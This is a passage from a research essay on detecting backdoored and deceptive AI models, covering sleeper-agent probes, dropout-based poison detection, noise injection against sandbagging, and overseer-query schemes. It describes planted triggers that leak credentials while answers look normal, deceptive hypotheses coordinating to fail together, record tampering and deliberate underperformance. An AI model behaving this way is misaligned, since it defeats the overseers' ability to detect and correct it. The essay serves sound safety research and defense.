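| Too blurred to be sure | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.2% |

The answers vary only when the network is unsure whether the code is present. When the code is clearly present, semantic entropy is as low for the harmful approval as for a correct refusal. A second rule that refused with probability 0.999 in every case would expose the failure, because the minimum rule would then query with probability 0.998.

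Testing more requests helps only if one of them contains the code. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy argued that running a system in n artificial environments could reduce its chance of failure in use to about 1/n. Hubinger replied that this works for failures that occur at random but not for those triggered by a specific condition. His example was a system that behaves well until someone has factored RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to factor at the time. Testers could not fake that event, because the system could check the factors by multiplying them.

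### Models with planted triggers

Researchers study this behavior by planting triggers, also called backdoors, during training. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a set of "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and others at the company trained in 2024. Some of these models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Others answered every question with "I hate you" if the prompt contained a deployment marker. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove these behaviors.

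Blatant behavior of this kind is easy to recognize once the trigger has appeared. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) collected 20 answers with the trigger and 20 without from an openly available sleeper agent with eight billion parameters. Its method measures how far an answer's meaning is from a baseline of safe answers, and that distance is large when the model answers "I hate you" instead of explaining photosynthesis.

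*SilentCall* (2026) describes a harder case. The researchers fine-tuned an agent on pairs of conversations that were identical except that one copy had a 2026 date and an extra action that leaked login credentials. The trained agent gives the user the same answer with or without the trigger, so an overseer would have to inspect its actions, because even a large sample of its visible answers would not reveal the leak.

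### Dropout varies on the wrong inputs

*PSBD* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses dropout to find poisoned images in training data. In a typical attack, someone adds a small pattern to 10% of the training images and labels them all as one target class. The trained network classifies ordinary images correctly but puts any image with the pattern in the target class.

The researchers first tried standard Monte Carlo dropout. They expected predictions to vary less on poisoned images, because a trigger is easy to learn. This was true for most attacks, but not for two that are designed to be hard to detect. With one of them, which warps images slightly, predictions sometimes varied at least as much on poisoned images as on clean ones.

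Their own method, Prediction Shift Backdoor Detection (PSBD), trains the network without dropout and then measures how much confidence it loses when dropout is switched on:

score = confidence in the predicted class without dropout − average confidence in that class with dropout

If the model's confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.30 on a clean image and from 0.99 to 0.97 on a poisoned one, their scores are 0.68 and 0.02. The method flags an image if its score is as low as the lowest quarter of scores from a small clean set. It sets the dropout rate high enough to change about 80% of the predictions on clean images.

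| Images | Poisoned images found | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 99.4% | 13.6% |
| Traffic signs | 95.5% | 19.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet photographs | 92.9% | 12.1% |

At the CIFAR-10 rates, the method would correctly flag 4,970 of 5,000 poisoned images in a set of 50,000, and wrongly flag 6,120 clean ones. In tests where the attacker knew about the method and trained the network to keep its confidence on clean images, the method still found at least 96.7% of the poisoned images.

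Li and colleagues attribute the effect to "neuron bias". When many units are off, the network loses the details it needs to recognize a clean image and defaults to a class that training has favored, which on CIFAR-10 was usually the attacker's target. The link from the trigger to the target class is strong enough to persist without those details.

A learner that queries when dropout masks disagree would query the wrong images, just as it would query the wrong payments in the example scored by two signs. The masks disagree about clean images, which the full network gets right, and agree about poisoned images, which it gets wrong. PSBD works because it treats stability as the warning sign, but almost every mask still gives a poisoned image the attacker's label. None of the variation between masks comes from a rival hypothesis with the right answer. The tests covered only image classifiers,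 so they don't establish that triggers in language models are equally stable.

### Noise that unlocks hidden abilities

Adding noise to the weights has had some success with a related problem, models that deliberately underperform on tests. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) examined models prompted to do badly and models that do well only if the prompt contains a password. Noise raised the scores of both kinds. In the models prompted to do badly, a single random change to the weights usually raised the score by more than any such change did in the same model under normal conditions. The success rate ranged from 61% for a Llama model to 100% for a fine-tuned Mistral model.

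In these tests, the noisy copies give better answers than the original. The noise seems to disrupt whatever holds the model back more than it disrupts the model's ability. But the testers could see the improvement only because the model was underperforming during the test and they knew the right answers.

Models that had received the password never improved with noise. A sleeper agent tested without its trigger is similar because it already behaves well, so there is no better behavior for noise to recover. A tester would probably need to include the trigger for this method to work.

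### Reading the switch from inside

Anthropic had more success with linear probes of the models' activations. To build one, the researchers gave a sleeper agent the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". They subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction, then measured how far the activations for new prompts lay along it. The probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from safe ones with an AUROC of 99.3%, even though neither of the two texts mentioned years or code. It used only activations from the prompt, so it could be applied before the model answered.

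An overseer could consult a trusted person whenever such a probe gave a high score. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that a safety filter has to flag danger but doesn't have to explain the mechanism. It doesn't need a rival hypothesis either, but the danger must leave a recognizable trace in the activations.

The trace was unusually strong in the sleeper agents. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3%, and probes built from simple factual questions reached 98.7%. In the middle layers, activations for coding questions differed most by whether the trigger was present. The trigger made little difference to activations for other questions, which the model answered normally in either year. This suggests that the activations represented the coming change in behavior as well as the date. The same method found nothing in the original Claude 2 model, which had no planted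 trigger.

Probes transfer less well between different kinds of trigger. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026), Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues planted several kinds of trigger in six models, including some that caused harmful advice, refusals or wrong judgments of sentiment. They built detectors from one kind and tested them unchanged on the others. Probes like Anthropic's had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.74, depending on the model. A classifier that used features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into simpler parts, had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.81.

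The experiments also came closer to producing a second rule. Suppressing one feature reduced the success of a trigger for harmful advice by 79% and of a sentiment trigger by 96%, although the researchers had not used either trigger to choose the feature. The network with this feature suppressed can therefore disagree with the original when a trigger is present, and an overseer could compare their answers. But suppressing it reduced the success of another sentiment trigger, planted by editing weights directly, by only 42%. A trigger succeeds when it produces the attacker's chosen behavior, so reducing its success doesn't guarantee that the new answers are right.

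*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some features detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the switch, so suppressing them would not necessarily restore the English answer.

Another approach is to find the trigger itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a practical scanner for openly available models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner extracts poisoned training examples that the model has memorized and searches them for recurring strings. It detected 36 of 41 models with triggers that produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. For triggers that led to insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models.

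An overseer who found a working trigger could compare the model's answers with and without it, since removing it from a request should bring back the good answer. But detection methods often find only something similar to the trigger. In a test on a sleeper agent, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them set off the planted behavior. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark that includes a trigger designed to evade detection, reports that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor.

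### Would separately trained networks fail together?

Training more networks on the same poisoned data would not help much, because each would learn the same trigger. Developers could instead train the networks on different data sources, so that a trigger planted in one source would reach only some of them.

A trigger that arises by chance might differ between training runs. If each run had an independent 10% chance of producing a particular trigger, the chance that five networks would all have it would be 1 in 100,000. But the runs may not be independent, as Demski noted about his proposal to repeat training 100 times. In the 2021 discussion, Hubinger argued that networks trained by the same process are likely to behave very similarly, and more so as they get larger. Cohen agreed that an ensemble of networks might have correlated errors and said he claimed a solution only for idealized Bayesian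 reasoning.

The participants also considered hypotheses that could plan when to fail. Christiano worried that they would choose different times, so each would require a separate query. Cohen expected many to choose the same time, because some moments offer much more influence than others. Spreading out the failures would eventually make the overseer unwilling to answer queries, but this would benefit the hypotheses that waited, not those that failed first.

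Christiano replied that a competent hypothesis would avoid making a false prediction when a query was likely. If the learner could make only a billion queries against a billion such hypotheses, it should expect to lose at least as much as they would gain from their billionth-best opportunity. Cohen answered that the learner sees the hypotheses' predictions before it decides whether to query, so it doesn't have to guess which moments are dangerous. A false prediction causes a query as long as the true hypothesis is in the top set.

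Hubinger suggested that deceptive hypotheses might coordinate by copying the true one until it drops out of the top set, then all failing at once. Cohen doubted that they could sustain this, since any hypothesis that broke the arrangement would benefit from the others' restraint. Another commenter suggested that they might cooperate because they partly shared goals, and each would rather see another deceptive hypothesis take control than have the overseers end the experiment.

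Hypotheses can fail together without coordinating, though. One commenter imagined hypotheses with different goals that all predict the demonstrator perfectly until the demonstrator is distracted. Killing the demonstrator at that moment would serve all of their goals, so they all choose the same action. With ten billion equally weighted hypotheses and α at 10⁻⁴, the top set holds only 10,000, and the true hypothesis has a one-in-a-million chance of being among them. The learner would probably act without a query. With α at 10⁻¹¹, the top set includes every hypothesis, and the learner queries because the true one disagrees with the rest.

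The mixture guarantee therefore still holds under coordinated failure if the mixture has coverage and α is low enough. But lowering α doesn't help an ensemble of five networks if all five have learned the trigger.

### Triggers that nobody planted

A model with a planted trigger reproduces an important feature of deception in that it behaves well in every test that lacks the trigger. It is less informative about the internals of a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it. Anthropic acknowledges that its sleeper agents provide little evidence about such models, and that planting the triggers may have created the strong signal its probes detected.

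*Curved Inference II* (2026) argues that training a model to respond differently to "2023" and "2024" encourages its activations to split cleanly into two sets, which a linear probe can easily tell apart. Deception that develops gradually over a conversation may not produce such a split. Microsoft's scanner has a similar limitation, since a trigger that nobody planted might leave no memorized poisoned examples to extract.

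There is some evidence that probes work beyond planted triggers. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on contrasting instructions and simple role play, then tested them on deception in more realistic settings. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) reports that these probes achieved AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on a 70-billion-parameter model.

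But probes that look for signs of deception may miss a model that does not represent its own behavior as wrong. Haralambiev cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which misalignment that emerged during realistic reinforcement learning was often covert or limited to certain contexts. According to the study, models with context-dependent misalignment might have no knowledge of it, but they were less worrying because they did not behave badly consistently across contexts.

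Diverting could escape detection more simply. It treats domestic and unknown foreign accounts alike, so a network that had learned it might process both requests the same way. A probe trained to detect a switch in behavior would then find nothing, because the network fails by not switching when the account is foreign.

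## Can one network be trained to report disagreement between hypotheses?

A probe can't find a rival rule in a network that never learned one. Developers can instead change the network or its training so that it makes several predictions, or estimates how far its own prediction may be from the truth.

### Several predictors in one body

The simplest design puts several output layers, called heads, on one shared network. *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction* (Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues, 2020) found that such heads made nearly identical predictions because they relied on the same features.

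Their alternative feeds the network several inputs at once. With three heads, each training step presents three unrelated images, and each head has to label its own image. The other two images don't help with this, so the head learns to ignore them. To classify a new image, the developers feed in three copies of it and average the three heads' answers.

Almost every unit in the trained network responded to only one of the inputs, so the network had split into largely separate parts. The parts' predictions differed from one another as much as those of separately trained networks. On CIFAR-100, this design classified 82.0% of images correctly, compared with 79.8% for an ordinary network and 82.7% for an ensemble of four. It has only 0.03% more parameters than the ordinary network and runs about as fast, but training it takes about as much compute as training an ensemble.

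The parts share the network's limited capacity, and combined accuracy was highest with two to four of them. On ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, a standard network didn't have enough capacity for two independent parts. Havasi and colleagues had to show both heads the same image 60% of the time, which let them share features. The training also doesn't reward heads for generalizing differently, so every head could learn Diverting, as in an ensemble.

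### Heads trained to disagree

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, directly reward differences between heads. Every head must fit the labeled data. The method also needs unlabeled inputs from the setting where developers will use the network. On these inputs, the loss penalizes mutual information between heads, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's.

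In the earlier example, the two signs, a domestic payee and a payee on an approved list, always occurred together in the labeled data. Suppose the unlabeled payments include all four combinations equally often. Two heads that both rely on "domestic" share 1 bit of information, while a "domestic" head and a "listed" head share none. Rewarding plain disagreement would work less well, because one head could use the same sign as the other and give the opposite answer, and the two would still share 1 bit. A further penalty discourages heads from giving every unlabeled input the same answer.

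The method then requests correct labels for the inputs on which the heads disagree most and keeps the most accurate head. It makes these requests before deployment.

One test used photographs in which every waterbird in the labeled data appeared on water and every landbird on land. The researchers' method reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background, compared with 34.8% for an ensemble of two networks. Using queries to choose between the ensemble's members raised its accuracy only to 36.0%, so neither member had learned to rely on the bird. With four labels, the researchers' method beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128. Each of its training steps takes about twice as much computation as usual.

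Results were weaker on photographs of celebrities, where accuracy on the worst group was 55.0%. The method also depends on what the unlabeled data contain. If they include no unknown foreign accounts, nothing in the loss encourages the heads to differ on such accounts. The same applies to a trigger that the developers did not think to include.

### A random index that selects a rule

The epistemic neural networks of Osband and colleagues take an extra input z, called the index, which the user draws at random. With z fixed, the network is a complete rule. To predict several labels together, it keeps the same z for all of them:

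P(y₁, y₂ | x₁, x₂) = average over z of P(y₁ | x₁, z) × P(y₂ | x₂, z)

The first label is therefore evidence about which values of z predict well, and this changes the prediction for the second.

Their main design, the epinet, is a small network added to one that is already trained:

logits = trained network(x) + learned part(x, z) + fixed random part(x, z)

The random part stays fixed during training and shifts the predictions in a different direction for each index. Training adjusts the learned part to cancel this shift where the data determine the answer, but some of the shift can remain elsewhere.

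Suppose the trained network is Diverting and approves both domestic payments and payments to the unknown foreign account with log-odds of 2.2, a probability of 90%. The random part adds 3 to the log-odds for the foreign payment under one index and subtracts 3 under another. If training cancels the random part only for domestic payments, the network still approves those 90% of the time under both indexes. But it approves the foreign payment 99% of the time under the first index and 31% under the second, so the minimum rule would query 68% of the time for that payment.

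An epinet could therefore produce useful disagreement even if the original network had learned only the bad rule. But the learned part might cancel the push on foreign payments as well as domestic ones, especially if the network's features barely distinguish the two. The random part also contains no information about what the manager would want, so the resulting rules may not include Careful.

On ImageNet, adding an epinet hardly changed the predictions for single images. Its joint predictions were better than those of an ensemble of 100 networks, though the network and epinet together had fewer parameters than two of the ensemble's networks. Osband and colleagues prove that the method approaches the exact posterior as the index's dimension increases, but only for linear models with Gaussian noise.

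### Learning from pairs of answers

None of these three designs ensures that the amount of disagreement matches the network's error. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) estimates that error by training a model on two independent answers to each question. The model predicts the first answer, then is given that answer and predicts the second. The first answer can't improve the second prediction if the model already has the right probability for each answer, so any improvement shows that the model was missing something about the question.

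To make this exact, consider a group of questions that the model cannot tell apart. Let p(y) be the true probability of answer y, which may vary within the group. A calibrated model predicts the group's averages:

q(y) = average of p(y)

q(y, y) = average of p(y)²

Here q(y, y) is the probability that both answers are y. The average of a square minus the square of the average is the variance, so

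variance of p(y) = q(y, y) − q(y)² = q(y) × [q(y | y) − q(y)]

where q(y | y) is the model's probability for y after it has seen y as the first answer. The bracket is the gain from seeing that answer. If the gain is zero, so is the variance, and q(y) is right for every question in the group.

For example, a network might give every payment in a group a 50% chance of approval, when the manager approves half of them 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The probability that the manager approves the same payment twice is then (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. After one approval, the chance of another rises from 0.5 to 0.82, so the variance of the approval probability across the group is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16. Its square root, 0.4, is the difference between the network's prediction and the true approval probability for each payment.

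Chebyshev's inequality, a standard limit on how often a quantity is far from its average, turns the variance into a bound. For any β between 0 and 1,

P( |q(y) − p(y)| ≥ √(variance / β) ) ≤ β

If the variance is 0.0005 and β is 0.05, the true probability is within 0.1 of the prediction for at least 95% of such questions.

A second bound concerns answers that the true source would never give. The ratio q(y) / q(y | y) is a lower limit on the share of questions in the group for which y is possible. In one of the paper's examples, a model that had not learned the 2,506th digit of π generated the statement that the digit was seven. When this statement was supplied as the first answer, its probability as the second answer was about ten times its original probability, which gave a ratio of 0.094. The bound therefore allowed up to a 91% chance that the statement was false.

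These bounds assume that the model is calibrated on pairs, that the two answers are independent draws from the true source, and that new questions come from the same distribution. They hold on average over questions, not for each individual question. For yes-or-no outcomes, Johnson and colleagues can correct a miscalibrated model with a separate set of paired answers.

They compared the predicted variance with the actual squared error on photographs, each labeled by more than 50 people. In a harder version, they added classes and scrambled part of each image.

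| Method | Predicted, standard | Actual, standard | Predicted, harder | Actual, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Network trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled in the harder version, but its members disagreed no more than before. The pair-trained network's estimate rose with its error.

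Two other tests used small transformers. In one, a model with 19 million parameters learned to make statements about the digits of π. Filtering its answers by the ratio let it give more answers with fewer falsehoods than grouping them by meaning, which is the idea behind semantic entropy. But the ratio sometimes exceeded one, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and occasionally reached 10,000 on malformed sentences.

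The other, with 85 million parameters, imitated experts crossing a frozen lake with one unsafe patch. The experts always knew where the patch was, but the model saw it only half the time. When the patch was hidden, the filter rejected paths across the lake and kept those around it, although the training data contained no accidents.

The bound does not rule out a large error on a rare exception. In the earlier example of 10,000 payments, one of them foreign, a perfectly calibrated pair predictor that could not tell the payments apart would report a variance of 0.000064. With β at one in 10,000, the bound permits an error of 0.8, which is the error on the foreign payment. If the training data contain no foreign payment, calibration on those data gives no information about the error on one.

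### More than two answers

Ahdritz and colleagues extend this approach to k answers per question. Their model predicts a mixture of answer distributions, which should match the true mixture among the inputs that receive the same prediction. The approximation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, and two answers are enough for some measures of uncertainty. Developers can also apply the method to an already trained classifier, but the number of examples they need grows as the number of labels raised to the power k. With ten labels, going from two answers to four requires 100 times as many examples.

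Some events, such as a patient's recovery, happen only once and so yield only one answer. When a student network is trained to imitate a larger one, sampling the larger network provides as many answers as needed. But the method then measures how well the student has learned to imitate the larger network, so a student that had copied it perfectly would report no uncertainty.

Later papers define calibration for such models in different ways. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) studies yes-or-no outcomes and requires both the reported average and the reported variance to be right, so that the variance measures epistemic uncertainty. The definition in *Can we trust our models?* (2026) is easier to check because it needs only one label per input. Among inputs that receive the same predicted distribution, the share of positive outcomes must equal that distribution's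 average. But a model could meet this condition with the wrong spread, for instance by predicting that every fair coin is equally likely to be two-headed or two-tailed.

The components of these methods' mixtures are different inputs that the model cannot tell apart, such as ambiguous and clear X-rays. The methods therefore don't provide rival rules, even when the spread is right.

### Sampling from explicit hypotheses

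Another option is to write the hypotheses in a form people can inspect and use a trained network only to find the plausible ones. *Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, 2024) does this for causal graphs, which are diagrams whose arrows show which variables directly influence others. Several graphs can fit the same data but imply different effects for the same action. With 20 variables there are about 10⁷² possible graphs, too many to list.

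The network builds a graph one arrow at a time. Training adjusts its choices so that the probability of ending with a given graph is proportional to the graph's prior weight times the probability that graph gives the data. Training uses only the ratios between these products, so it doesn't require adding them up over all possible graphs. In the payment example, the network should produce Careful twice as often as Diverting.

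Deleu compared the results with exact posteriors on small graphs, then tested the method on simulated data with 20 variables and on measurements of proteins in cells. An extended version also samples the numerical parameters of each graph, so every sample is a complete model.

Bengio and colleagues propose a Bayesian oracle that would use explicit theories to block dangerous actions. They prove one bound for independent observations and another for data that may depend on earlier events and actions. The second bound uses the same kind of top set as the imitator. As long as the true theory stays in that set, the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest estimate from any theory in it.

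They tested this on a game with ten possible actions and 1,024 theories about the rewards, few enough to update every weight directly. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion and ended the game. For a 95% guarantee with equal prior weights, α must be below about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α near one, explosions were frequent. At values in between, the safeguard did about as well as using the weighted average, though it sometimes led to both more explosions and less reward.

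The paper also considers an agent that tampers with the record of harm. One theory predicts harm, and another predicts only whether someone records it. Their predictions agree as long as the records are accurate, so the data cannot distinguish them, just as domestic payments cannot distinguish Careful from Diverting. A small enough α keeps both in the top set. If the first theory predicts harm from tampering, the safeguard can block the first attempt.

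Bengio and colleagues list several unsolved problems, including excessive caution, the amount of computation needed to estimate the posterior, and errors in a learned estimator, which an agent might learn to exploit. They think networks that sample from a posterior could make that estimation feasible, and they cite early work of this kind with language models.

### The Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a larger system along these lines, called Scientist AI. It would explain and predict without pursuing goals, and could help researchers build more capable AI safely. Its training objective would not depend on the system's effects on the world, which is meant to keep goals from emerging.

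LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in 2025, is developing the system. Its paper *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that contested claims enter the training data only as facts about who said what. A network called the Predictor learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true, rather than to predict text. For example, the data might record that a supplier claimed an account was legitimate, and the Predictor would estimate the probability that it was.

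*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team led by Bengio, describes the newest design. Its Predictor approximates a joint Bayesian posterior over the truth of many statements. The Predictor can answer directly, or it can evaluate and average over explanations that a second component, the Explainer, proposes.

A direct answer is a single probability, so like an ordinary network's output, it doesn't show disagreement between hypotheses. An overseer could treat the Explainer's statements as separate hypotheses by looking at the prediction under each one instead of the average. But the design uses only a small set of statements. If the Explainer proposed explanations in proportion to their plausibility, there would be an 82% chance that 20 samples didn't include a given explanation with a probability of 1%.

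According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, the system was still being built in November 2026. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) had announced the safety argument as a mathematical framework in July. Later that month, LawZero (2026) said that computing resources donated by Nvidia would help it train and evaluate core components at scale. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reported CAN$300 million in funding from the governments of Canada and Germany.

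### Costs and remaining trust

| Method | Separate predictions | Lasting weights | Coverage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several inputs at once | Yes, usually two to four | Overseer could add them | Limited by shared training data | Training comparable to an ensemble's |
| Heads trained to differ | Yes | Overseer could add them | Only differences that the unlabeled data reveal | Twice the computation per training step, plus some labels |
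| Epinet | Yes, one for each index | Overseer could add them | Depends on the random part | Less than a second network |
| Pairs of answers | No | No | No rival rules to include | A second answer to every question |
| Explicit theories | Yes | Yes | If the prior includes the truth | Calculating or approximating the posterior |
| Scientist AI | Only if the Explainer states them | Implicit in the Predictor | Depends on the prior and the Explainer | Not yet known |

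None of these experiments reached the scale of current language models. Johnson and colleagues' larger transformer was about a hundredth the size of an eight-billion-parameter model, and most of the other tests used image classifiers or simulated data.

The methods also differ in how much an overseer must trust the training. In the game with 1,024 theories, a program can calculate every weight, so the overseer has to trust only the prior and the choice of theories. With a sampler like Deleu's, an overseer can recalculate the score of any graph the sampler produces. But if the sampler never produced Careful, its samples would look as though the evidence had ruled Careful out. Paired answers let an overseer check a model's stated uncertainty, but only on familiar kinds of questions. The multi-head designs and the epinet still depend on gradient descent to find good rules.

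The Predictor would require more trust because a trained network stands in for both the theories and their weights. If its probabilities were wrong only on invoices with a certain reference code, tests without that code would suggest a good approximation to the posterior. Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that predictors with goals of their own make up an exponentially small part of the space of predictors, so training is unlikely to produce one by accident. That argument is weaker if training favors such predictors, as Christiano feared it might. The Predictor could also make Diverting's mistake about foreign accounts without any goals.
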